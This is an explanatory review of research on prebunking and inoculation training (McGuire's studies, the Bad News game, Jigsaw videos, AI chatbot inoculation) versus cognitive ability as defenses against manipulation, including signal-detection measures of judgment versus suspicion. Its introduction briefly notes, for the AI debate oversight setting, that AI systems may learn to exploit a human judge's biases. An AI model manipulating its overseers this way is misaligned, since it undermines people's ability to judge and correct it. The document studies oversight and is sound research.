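# Inoculation training and cognitive ability as defenses against manipulation

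## What is being compared, and how is protection measured?

Inoculation, or prebunking, is training that prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it. The trainer warns of a coming attempt, shows a weakened example of it and explains how to refute it. Much of this training is technique-based, meaning that people learn to recognize a method of manipulation, such as the false dichotomy, rather than to rebut one particular claim. It comes as games, short videos, texts and chatbot conversations. The other possible defense is cognitive ability, the general capacity to reason and learn that intelligence tests measure, which people have before any such training.

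Suppose a hospital manager must decide whether to buy a scheduling system. The seller, who may be trying to mislead, has sent a persuasive written case arguing that the hospital must buy this year or its waiting lists will keep growing. A manager who has had some training might recognize the false dichotomy because the trainer showed several like it. An untrained manager who reasons unusually well might also see through it by asking what else shortens a waiting list, and might notice that the seller's savings figures do not add up. Both managers have some protection, and the question is which has more, and against what. A hospital can train the managers it already has, but to get more cognitive ability it would mostly have to pick different managers.

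The comparison matters for AI safety because some proposals for keeping advanced systems safe depend on human judges who are hard to fool. Supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check is known as the problem of scalable oversight. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person, decides between them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, warn that AI systems may learn to exploit a judge's biases, which is called judge hacking. An overseer, as the term is used here, is anyone who must judge whether an AI system's answers, arguments or actions deserve trust. Nearly all the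 evidence on both defenses comes from ordinary people rating headlines and posts, so any conclusion about overseers is an inference from a different task.

### Manipulation, misinformation and honest persuasion

Persuasion is the broad term for any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion, called "honest persuasion" below, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. On this account, deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

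Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with clear cases. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss and need not involve a trick, so manipulation is not always hidden or deceptive. Not every appeal to feeling is manipulative, either. A graphic warning about smoking, for example, may add no new information and still not be obviously manipulative.

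Readers can see the words of an argument but usually not the motive behind them, so the training has to rely on outward signs. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, lists polarizing rhetoric, conspiratorial thinking and playing on the emotions among the signs that inoculation teaches. Honest writers can also be angry or frightened, and Stafford notes that opinions vary on whether any surface signs reliably identify misinformation.

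Misinformation is defined more by its content than by its method. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 150 academic experts chose among definitions, and the most popular, at 43 percent, was "false and misleading information". Another 30 percent wanted to add that it is spread unintentionally. Only 11 percent chose "false information" alone. Most experiments cover less than the most popular definition, since they mainly use news that fact-checkers have found to be false.

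A true claim can be part of a manipulation. Suppose the seller writes that waiting times fell by a fifth at a hospital that bought the system. The sentence is accurate, but the seller chose that hospital from thirty customers, and waiting times didn't change at most of the others. Framing can have a similar effect without omitting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate, though the two figures describe the same operation. Whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient is disputed.

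The opposite case is a false claim stated in plain, neutral language. For example, an analyst with no stake in the sale might misread the contract and report a price that is a third too low. A manager trained to spot manipulation techniques would find none in the report, and could catch the error only by checking the contract or knowing what such systems cost.

Accurate but misleading material can also do more harm than outright falsehood. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand of vaccine-related links on Facebook in the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They measured how 130 headlines changed people's intentions to get vaccinated, used those results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and multiplied by the number of viewers. Vaccine-skeptical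 content that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions an estimated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. It was less persuasive per view, but far more people saw it. The most-viewed link, from a well-regarded news outlet, had a headline suggesting that a doctor had died two weeks after vaccination, though the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. The factor of 46 is rough because it is extrapolated from survey answers, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a good deal. A test made up only of fact-checked falsehoods would leave out the kind of content that reduced vaccination intentions most.

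### What studies mean by ability

Claims that "smarter" people resist misinformation rest on several different measures, and studies often let one stand for another.

Intelligence tests measure how well people can do on various problems involving words, numbers or patterns. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is much shorter, and each of its problems has a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (Toplak et al., 2011) describes the test as a measure of the tendency to override a wrong first response and think further.

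Researchers disagree about how far cognitive reflection differs from intelligence. Shane Frederick, who introduced the CRT in 2005, found a correlation of 0.43 with a short IQ test. In a meta-analysis, *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, Otero and colleagues (2022) found that general intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 percent of the variation in cognitive reflection, and they found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. But Toplak and colleagues found that the CRT predicted performance on a wide range of reasoning problems even after they statistically controlled for cognitive ability and thinking dispositions. Both results can hold, because a test can measure mostly intelligence and skill with numbers and still pick up something that the usual intelligence tests miss. When people with high CRT scores are good at spotting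 false headlines, the reason could therefore be general intelligence, ease with arithmetic, or a habit of checking one's first answer. To distinguish these explanations, a study must at least give the same people an intelligence test as well. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) added CRT items that need no arithmetic, which reduces the overlap with numeracy but not with intelligence.

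Studies usually measure education as years of schooling or highest degree. It correlates with cognitive ability, but also with family background and with what a person has studied. Fewer than half of the 150 surveyed experts agreed that lack of education is a reason people believe misinformation, while most agreed that lack of cognitive reflection is. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, but they are a reason not to treat a result about degrees as a result about reasoning.

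A thinking disposition is what a person tends to do with whatever ability they have. The most relevant one here is actively open-minded thinking, which includes reflectiveness, tolerance of ambiguity and willingness to consider evidence against one's favored beliefs. Hubeny and colleagues measured it by asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with 13 statements, such as that one should always consider evidence that goes against one's opinions. Such a scale measures what people endorse, which may differ from what they do. People who score high can also still show myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's views and reject those that don't, whether or not they are true, so this bias has to be measured separately, from people's judgments of the claims.

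### Telling better judgment from more suspicion

Suppose people catch 60 percent of manipulative items before training and 75 percent after it. We can't tell from the catch rate alone whether they have become better at telling manipulation from honest argument or are just flagging more of everything, including honest arguments.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates the two. H is the share of manipulative items that the judge flags (hits), and F is the share of honest items that the judge flags (false alarms). In this theory, each item gives the judge an impression of how manipulative it is. Manipulative items look more manipulative on average, but some look honest, and some honest items look manipulative. Plotted by strength, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of item, which are assumed to be equally wide in the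 simplest version of the theory. The judge sets a threshold and flags every item whose impression is above it.

Two numbers describe such a judge. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them. Both can be worked out from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

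c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve with that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the center. Half of the curve lies below the center, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the center, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

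An untrained judge flags 60 percent of manipulative items and 30 percent of honest ones. Since 30 percent of honest items pass the threshold, it lies 0.52 standard deviations above the center of the honest curve. Since 60 percent of manipulative items pass it, it lies 0.25 standard deviations below the center of the manipulative curve. The distance between the two centers, d′, is therefore about 0.78. The midpoint between them is 0.39 above the honest center, and c is the threshold's distance above that midpoint, 0.14. A positive c means that the judge tends not to flag items, and a negative c means the opposite.

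| Judge | Manipulative items flagged (H) | Honest items flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Merely more suspicious | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Better at discriminating | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

The suspicious judge and the discriminating judge catch the same amount of manipulation, but the suspicious judge is hardly better than the untrained judge at telling manipulative arguments from honest ones. It catches more manipulation by also rejecting more honest arguments. The number of extra honest arguments it rejects for each extra catch depends on how common manipulation is. If 100 of 1,000 arguments are manipulative, the untrained judge catches 60 and wrongly flags 270 honest ones. The suspicious judge catches 75 and wrongly flags 405. The discriminating judge also catches 75 but wrongly flags only 225. More suspicion can still be worthwhile,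 since missing a manipulative argument may do far more harm than rejecting an honest one. But anyone can become more suspicious on request, without learning anything about manipulation.

Many studies report a simpler measure, discernment, which is the difference between a person's average ratings of honest and manipulative items. For yes-or-no judgments, it equals H minus F. In the table, discernment reflects the judges' ability fairly, at 30 points for both the untrained and the suspicious judge and 50 for the discriminating one. But a change in suspicion alone can also change discernment and be mistaken for a change in judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test, one with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, the other with 98 and 50. The differences are 68 and 48 points, yet both people have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in how readily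 they say yes.

The d′ measure also has weaknesses. It is undefined when someone flags all or none of the items of one kind, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. Researchers then have to adjust the rate slightly away from 0 or 1. The measure also needs many items. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used only two false news items, so each person's hit rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. And if the two curves are not equally wide, d′ can change with the threshold. Some researchers therefore plot hits against false alarms across many thresholds, in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it. An area of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

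Not all papers on misinformation define a hit in the same way. Hubeny and colleagues define it as a true item judged true, as does *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. Reversing this definition leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. In the first study by Hubeny and colleagues, people judged 46 percent of true political headlines and 28 percent of false ones to be true. In the convention used here, they flagged 72 percent of the false headlines and 54 percent of the true ones. Their average d′ is 0.52 either way, but the published c of 0.38 becomes −0.38. These participants were also sorting true from false, not manipulative from honest, so their d′ measures a related but different skill. Hubeny and colleagues also used c to measure myside bias, by computing it separately for headlines that suited a person's politics and headlines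 that did not, and taking the difference.

Most studies report the size of a training effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Recchia and colleagues call a d of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average trained person scores higher than about 58 percent of untrained people. Cohen's d is different from d′, which compares how one person judges two kinds of item.

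## What does the training teach, and how much better do people then spot the techniques?

### McGuire's experiments

In the early 1960s, when most persuasion researchers were studying how to change people's beliefs, the psychologist William McGuire wanted to know how to make a belief hard to change. He started with truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people almost never hear them questioned, and he thought this made them fragile. Someone who has never heard an argument against yearly medical checkups has had no practice answering one, much as a person raised in a germ-free room has built up no immunity. Giving that person more reasons for checkups would help little, because the reasons seem to state the obvious. A weak attack, followed by its refutation, might provoke the person into preparing a defense.

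McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested two kinds of defense on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking and underlined the key clause in each paragraph they read. In a refutational defense, McGuire called the belief obviously true, warned that people occasionally hear misguided attacks on it, and rebutted two of these attacks in detail, such as the argument that yearly checkups would swamp the clinics. A supportive defense gave only arguments for the belief, such as that checkups catch illness early. The attack was a confident 600-word essay that cited supposed research against the belief.

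Students who read nothing rated the beliefs at 12.44 on average, on a scale from 1 to 15. Those who read an attack with no defense averaged 9.94. Students who had first read a refutation averaged 12.16 if the attack used the arguments they had just seen refuted, but 9.96 if it used new arguments, about the same as students with no defense. The supportive defense raised belief the most when no attack followed, to 13.48, but after an attack belief fell to 10.54. So the students' confidence in a belief before an attack was a poor guide to how well it would withstand one.

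Some of the results fit the vaccine comparison less well. The defenses worked about as well after the attack as before it. Refutation also failed to protect people against new arguments, though it had done so in two earlier experiments. In those experiments at least two days passed between the defense and the attack, and McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own arguments. Students who read both kinds of defense had some protection against new arguments immediately, ending at about 11.25, perhaps because the supportive passage supplied arguments they would otherwise have had to think of themselves.

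In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, with 679 Dutch students. It tested defenses of two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. Two to seven days after the defense, the students read a strong attack. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated students and 2.40 among those who had read only supportive arguments. The inoculated students' smaller drop comes partly from a lower starting point, since reading the counterarguments seems to have lowered their confidence a little straight away. They still finished 0.6 points above the untreated group. On the antibiotics belief alone, they did not hold up significantly better than untreated students.

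Fransen and colleagues call the two parts of such training threat and refutational pre-emption, which presents a weakened attack and answers it. Threat is the realization that one's belief is open to attack, and an unexpected counterargument can create it even without an explicit warning. Threat motivates people to resist, while the refutation gives them material to use and an example of how to do it.

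### From claims to techniques: the Bad News game

McGuire's method requires the trainer to know which belief will be attacked, and preferably with which arguments. This is hard when new false claims appear every day. The trainer must also be sure of the facts, which is difficult in politics. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues argue in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) that different pieces of misinformation often rely on the same few techniques, so people who learn a technique can recognize it in future claims. Jon Roozenbeek described this change as "shifting the target from ideas to tactics" in the University of Cambridge's *Fake news vaccine works*.

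Technique-based training also tries to improve how people judge messages on any topic and from any side, without targeting their beliefs, whereas McGuire tried to protect a belief that people already held.

The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game in which the player produces fake news on a simulated social media site. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, built it around six techniques, and the player earns a badge for each. Suppose a player wants people to believe that a town's tap water is making children ill. The player could use impersonation by posting from an account that looks like the town health office, emotion by describing one sick child in frightening detail, and polarization by blaming the rich part of town, where everyone supposedly drinks bottled water. A conspiracy theory could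 claim that tests have found nothing because officials are hiding the results. If a fact-checker objects, the player could discredit the fact-checker instead of answering. Trolling would mean baiting people into angry replies so that the quarrel keeps spreading.

Players score points for using the techniques well and get warnings along the way about how fake news works in real life. The examples are a weakened dose because they are mild and often absurd. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* calls this active inoculation because players work out the manipulation for themselves, whereas McGuire's students in 1961 only read about it. The hope is that players will also remember it longer. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes a five-minute version for people who have already played, in which they choose three techniques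 to review and use them in a new chapter.

In the first study, players rated the reliability of real and fake news items before and after the game. According to the University of Cambridge, about fifteen minutes of play lowered the perceived reliability of fake news by 21 percent on average and left ratings of real news unchanged. The people who had been most easily fooled improved most. That last result is weaker than it sounds because the study had no control group, and people who score unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, even without playing a game in between.

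Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, added the missing control group, who played an unrelated game. The 196 participants judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing. The Bad News players improved more at spotting the techniques. They also became more confident in their judgments, but only if their ratings had moved in the right direction. Since all 18 headlines were fake, a player who had become warier of everything would also have improved. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports two larger experiments that used real-life examples. Players again rated misinformation as less reliable, but their trust in real news fell slightly on some sets of items and rose on another. The next section covers whether such gains are partly added suspicion.

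### Ninety-second videos

Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five short animated videos that could be shown as advertisements to people who hadn't chosen to play a training game. The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies, scapegoating, and ad hominem attacks, which target the speaker instead of the argument. In each video, a narrator warns of an attempt to mislead, explains what is wrong with the technique, and gives a harmless example, in one case from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The team kept politics out of the examples so that viewers would not feel their own side was under attack.

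Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, describe the scripts of six newer videos in more detail. The one about fake experts lasts about 90 seconds. The narrator first defines the technique as misusing credentials, or boasting of unverified ones, to get what one wants. A comic example follows, Dr. Trusmi, who holds a "GhD in cashology" from the University of Multilevel Marketing and sells business and health advice. The narrator then explains that the law does not protect the word "expert", so anyone may use it, and that people fake credentials to make money, to get onto television or to advance a political goal. The video ends by warning viewers not to rely on one person's credentials but to check the evidence and each expert's background.

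Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the original five videos in six randomized studies with 6,464 American participants. Half watched an inoculation video and half watched a video of similar length about freezer burn. Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts, none on topics used in the videos. Each post had two versions on the same subject, one that used the technique and one that was neutral, and each person saw one version at random. People rated from 1 to 7 whether the post used the technique, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. The main result for each question was discernment, the difference between ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts.

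| Video | Technique recognition (d) | Trust (d) | Sharing (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Differences in discernment between trained and untrained people, as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.*

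The effect on technique recognition ranged from d = 0.28 to d = 0.68. At the low end, the average trained person did better than about 61 percent of untrained people, and at the high end, better than about 75 percent. That is a large gain for a 90-second cartoon. For comparison, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research in which written tips on spotting false news improved detection of false headlines by d = 0.20. The gains were weakest for scapegoating, possibly because untrained people already recognized it fairly well. The benefit did not depend consistently on politics, education, or scores on tests of reflection and numeracy.

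Part of the gain in recognition may come from learning vocabulary. In the false-dichotomy study, people rated the statement "This post contains a false dichotomy" a few minutes after half of them had learned what a false dichotomy is. Some of the others probably didn't know the term, so they would have scored poorly even if they saw that the argument was bad. Vocabulary can't explain the whole gain, because the effects were still 0.49 and 0.67 in the two studies of emotional language, where people only had to say whether a post was "manipulative", a familiar word. But viewers in those studies had just heard the researchers explain that emotional language counts as manipulation. The trust ratings are a fairer test because they require no special terms, and the effects on trust were a third to two-thirds as large as those on recognition.

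The six newer videos did less well. Biddlestone and colleagues tested three of them on 1,583 people in Britain and the other three on 1,603 people in the United States, again with a video about freezer burn as the control. This time, every question about technique was simply whether the post was manipulative.

| Video | Rise in ratings of manipulative posts (d) | Rise in discernment (d) |
|---|---|---|
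| Polarization | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.30 | 0.17* |
| Fake experts | 0.21 | 0.02* |
| Whataboutism | 0.22 | 0.16* |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.23 | 0.04* |
| Straw man | 0.29 | 0.23 |

*Differences between viewers of each video and the control group, for posts on the technique that the video taught. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.*

After each of the six videos, people rated the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative. But their ability to tell manipulative posts from honest ones improved significantly for only two videos, on polarization and on the straw man, the fallacy of attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument. The video on moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as sufficient evidence once someone has supplied it, raised suspicion of honest posts (d = 0.19) almost as much as of manipulative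 ones. Participants also argued against that video more than against the others, so its script may just have been confusing.

There are reasons not to read too much into the failures. Each person rated only four posts per technique, about two of each kind, which makes individual discernment scores noisy and tends to shrink the measured effect. Some of the supposedly honest posts were also debatable. One said that Exxon had known about the damage from fossil fuels since the 1950s and had funded media narratives to distract from it. A viewer who has just watched a video about conspiracy theories could reasonably flag that post as manipulative, even though Biddlestone and colleagues allow that it may be true. In an exploratory analysis that accounted for differences between posts, five of the six videos improved discernment of the technique they taught, and the goalposts video did not.

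Surprisingly, the video about a technique was not always the one that most helped people spot it. The straw man video improved discernment of whataboutism (deflecting criticism by pointing at someone else's behavior) more than the whataboutism video did (d = 0.37 versus 0.16). The polarization video helped people spot fake experts (0.22), while the fake experts video had little or no effect (0.02). If viewers were learning to match posts to a definition, each technique's own video should have helped most. Perhaps the better videos made people read all the posts more carefully, or perhaps the techniques overlap so much that a post using one often uses another.

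### Do the videos work outside the laboratory?

All of these participants were paid for their attention and took the test within minutes. To test the videos without those conditions, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of them, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements. About 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30 percent of them saw a four-option question about which technique a headline used. So did a matched group of users who had not seen the videos. In all, 22,632 people answered, half in each group. Those who had seen a video answered a median of 18 hours later.

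The viewers did only slightly better. The researchers measured the difference as Cohen's h, which compares two percentages and gives more weight to gaps near 0 or 100 percent. Near 50 percent, an h of 0.10 is a gap of 5 percentage points. Before the study, the researchers had named 0.10 as the smallest effect that would interest them. The result was 0.09, with 0.13 for the video on false dichotomies and 0.05 for the one on emotional language.

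The gain varied considerably by headline. It was largest (h = 0.21) for a headline that presented better schools and fighting street crime as the only two choices. It was almost zero (h = 0.01) for a headline promising that an airline's kindness to its passengers would make the reader tear up. The video had warned mostly about language meant to cause anger or outrage, so viewers may not have connected it with a heartwarming story. Because none of the headlines was neutral, the YouTube test could not measure discernment.

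The training makes little difference to any one viewer, but at about five cents per view, it could still be worth paying for across millions of people.

A newer field study on Instagram, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, January 2026), found a much larger effect. It tested a 19-second video on British users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. One to ten days later, users saw a poll asking which technique another headline used. In the trained group 59.6 percent answered correctly, against 38.2 percent in the control group (403 respondents in each, h = 0.43). When the researchers ran the poll again five months later, almost certainly with different respondents from the same two groups, the gap was similar, at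 66.4 percent against 44.0 percent.

It would be surprising if 19 seconds of video really did nearly five times as much as 90 seconds had done on YouTube, and then did not fade at all. The design leaves room for other explanations:

- The researchers could not assign people to the groups at random, because Instagram's advertising system does not allow it.
- Only people who had watched at least half of the video counted as trained, while the control group faced no such hurdle. Users who sit through half of an advertisement about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than those who swipe past.
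- Only about 1 percent of the users answered the poll, and Meta's software chose whom to show it to, partly by predicting who would respond.
- The whole test was one question with two possible answers. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the untrained group did worse than chance. Something in the question or the headline must have drawn them toward the wrong answer.

The five-month result does not show whether the video caused the gap. It would be remarkable for an effect of the video not to fade in that time, but a gap that existed because the trained group contained more attentive people should persist, since those people would still be more attentive. The steady gap is therefore at least as easy to explain by who was in the groups as by what they had learned. Viewers of the video also clicked a "learn more" link about three times as often as the control group (0.31 against 0.11 percent),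 as more interested people would. The YouTube comparison allowed self-selection too, because viewers could skip the advertisement, but its far larger sample, six headlines and four-way questions make it the better guide to a video's effect under real-world conditions.

### Chatbots and articles written by AI

Language models have made it easier to tailor the training to each person, and have led some researchers to return to McGuire's original approach of defending a particular belief. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a system called MindFort around a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot opens by taking the wrong side, for example on whether exercise helps mental health, and prompts the user to disprove one misconception after another. It is meant to draw out the user's own reasons rather than to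 lecture.

Each of the 61 people in the analysis went through four lessons on different topics. In one they talked with the chatbot, in one they read a supportive essay, in one they wrote their own rebuttals, and in one they had no training. After each lesson they read a persuasive essay that argued against the true claim and misused citations, then rated their certainty in the claim on McGuire's 15-point scale. Certainty fell by 0.5 points after the chatbot lesson, 1.6 after writing rebuttals, 1.8 after reading the supportive essay and 2.2 with no training.

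The statistical evidence behind those averages is weak. The direct comparison between the chatbot and no training was significant, but a test for any difference among the four conditions was not (p = 0.09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, the chatbot's advantage over no training shrank to 0.32 points, with a standard error of 0.38, so the true advantage could easily be zero. Some topics were easier to defend than others, and the attack had little effect on dental hygiene. The attack also came immediately after the lesson, which left people no time to develop further arguments of the kind McGuire had in mind. With about 60 people, the experiment is a promising pilot.

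In a far larger test, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, and 4,385 of them again the week after. GPT-4o wrote short articles refuting rumors about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls, such as registered voters who were dead or impossibly old. Most participants discussed the content of an article with a scripted chatbot, and about one in nine read the article itself. A control group got similar AI-written material on neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims, and rated their agreement with the rumors from 0 to 10.

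After people read the rumors, agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the trained group. Compared with the control group, the training lowered belief by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points at the second survey. The immediate effect appeared among Democrats, independents and Republicans, whose starting averages were far apart, at about 2.5, 4.4 and 7.0. These figures include everyone assigned to the training, even people who barely took part, and the effects were larger among those who engaged with it.

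Training also reduced voters' belief in rumors on the topic they had not covered, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 points after the election. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to election rumors. It could also have come from general reassurance about how elections work, since the chatbot could draw on background facts about election security as well as the article. Confidence in the national election did rise by 0.16 points at first, but the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero after the vote, when confidence depended heavily on whether people's side had won.

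The article reduced belief in the rumors about as well as the chatbot did. The article group had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the two. Still, when refuting a specific rumor, most of the effect seems to come from the content, and a page of text is much easier to provide than a conversation.

### Naming a technique and resisting it

The experiments on games and videos measured whether people recognize a technique, and sometimes whether they trust or would share a post that uses it. McGuire, Fransen, Szabó and Linegar instead measured whether people's beliefs change when someone attacks those beliefs. People can recognize a technique and still be swayed by it, as when a smoker identifies every trick in a cigarette advertisement but still wants a cigarette.

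van der Linden and colleagues point out that in laboratory studies, people who get better at identifying a technique also tend to rate misleading posts as less reliable. But they call identification "just one (first) step" in resisting manipulation. In the 2022 video studies, the effects were largest for recognizing the technique, smaller for trust and mostly smaller still for sharing. Of the six newer videos, only the one about the straw man changed what people said they would share. The effects on sharing may be smaller partly because few participants wanted to share any of the posts to begin with, so their intention to share could not fall much further.

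Fransen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that technique-based training leaves out a crucial part of McGuire's method. His refutations always addressed the topic of the coming attack and prompted people to think of reasons for their own position. Someone who has learned only to spot false dichotomies has no more reasons for their position than before. They argue that knowing a message is misleading may not stop it from influencing what a person believes.

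The experiments described here cannot settle that objection. Those that taught techniques did not measure whether a manipulative argument then changed people's minds, and those that did measure this had taught people about the particular claims. Settling it would take an experiment that teaches people a technique and, some time later, uses it to argue for something false on a subject the training never mentioned. Until someone runs that experiment, we don't know whether a manager who correctly labels the seller's letter a false dichotomy still comes away a little surer that the hospital has to buy this year.

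## Does training sharpen judgment or only make people more suspicious?

People rate fake headlines as less reliable after playing Bad News, which could reflect better judgment, more suspicion, or both. Researchers can distinguish these by checking whether players also rate true headlines as less reliable, but they gave true headlines little attention in early studies of the games. Basol and colleagues, for example, included three true headlines along with 18 fake ones but did not report how players rated the true ones.

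The dispute began with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's (2023) *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They reanalyzed the raw data from five published studies, four of Bad News and one of Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. They concluded that the games made players more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones.

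### How the reanalysis separated judgment from suspicion

Players in these studies had rated news items on a seven-point scale before and after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham turned the ratings into ROC curves, which show how well people separate true news from false news at every level of suspicion.

Suppose a player rates four true and four false headlines from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). Before the game, the true headlines get 6, 5, 5 and 3, and the false ones get 5, 4, 3 and 2. After the game, every rating is one point lower. The average for the false headlines has dropped from 3.5 to 2.5, which looks like progress only if we ignore the equal drop for the true ones.

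To draw the curve, a researcher converts the ratings into yes-or-no judgments, using each point on the scale in turn as the cutoff. At the strictest cutoff, only a rating of 1 counts as judging the headline false. At the next, a 1 or a 2 counts, and so on.

| Flagged if rated | Before: false flagged | Before: true flagged | After: false flagged | After: true flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
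| 2 or lower | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 or lower | 50% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 or lower | 75% | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 or lower | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 or lower | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the game, the pairs of percentages are the same as before, but moved up one row. On a graph they fall on the same curve, so the area under the curve stays at 0.78. That area is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A researcher who looked only at the cutoff of 3 would have seen the player flag more false headlines and no more true ones, and wrongly concluded that the player's judgment had improved.

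For suspicion, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index called B″D. If H is the share of false items that a person flags and F the share of true items, then

B″D = [HF − (1 − H)(1 − F)] / [HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)]

The index runs from −1 for someone who flags nothing to 1 for someone who flags everything. Of the three imaginary judges in the first section, the untrained one scores −0.22, the merely suspicious one 0.42 and the discriminating one 0. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham averaged each participant's index across six cutoffs.

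| Study | Group | People | Area under the curve | Suspicion (B″D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first survey | Players | 13,564 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Bad News against Tetris | Players | 96 | 0.73 to 0.75* | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| | Controls | 102 | 0.70 to 0.71* | 0.03 to 0.07* |
| Bad News with retests, experiment 1 | Players | 58 | 0.88 to 0.88* | −0.16 to 0.14 |
| | Controls | 60 | 0.87 to 0.86* | −0.21 to −0.14 |
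| Bad News with retests, experiment 2 | Players | 54 | 0.74 to 0.77* | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| | Controls | 56 | 0.71 to 0.71* | −0.01 to 0.03* |
| Go Viral!, study 1 | Players | 1,771 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, study 2 | Players | 151 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| | Controls | 235 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.08 to 0.11* |

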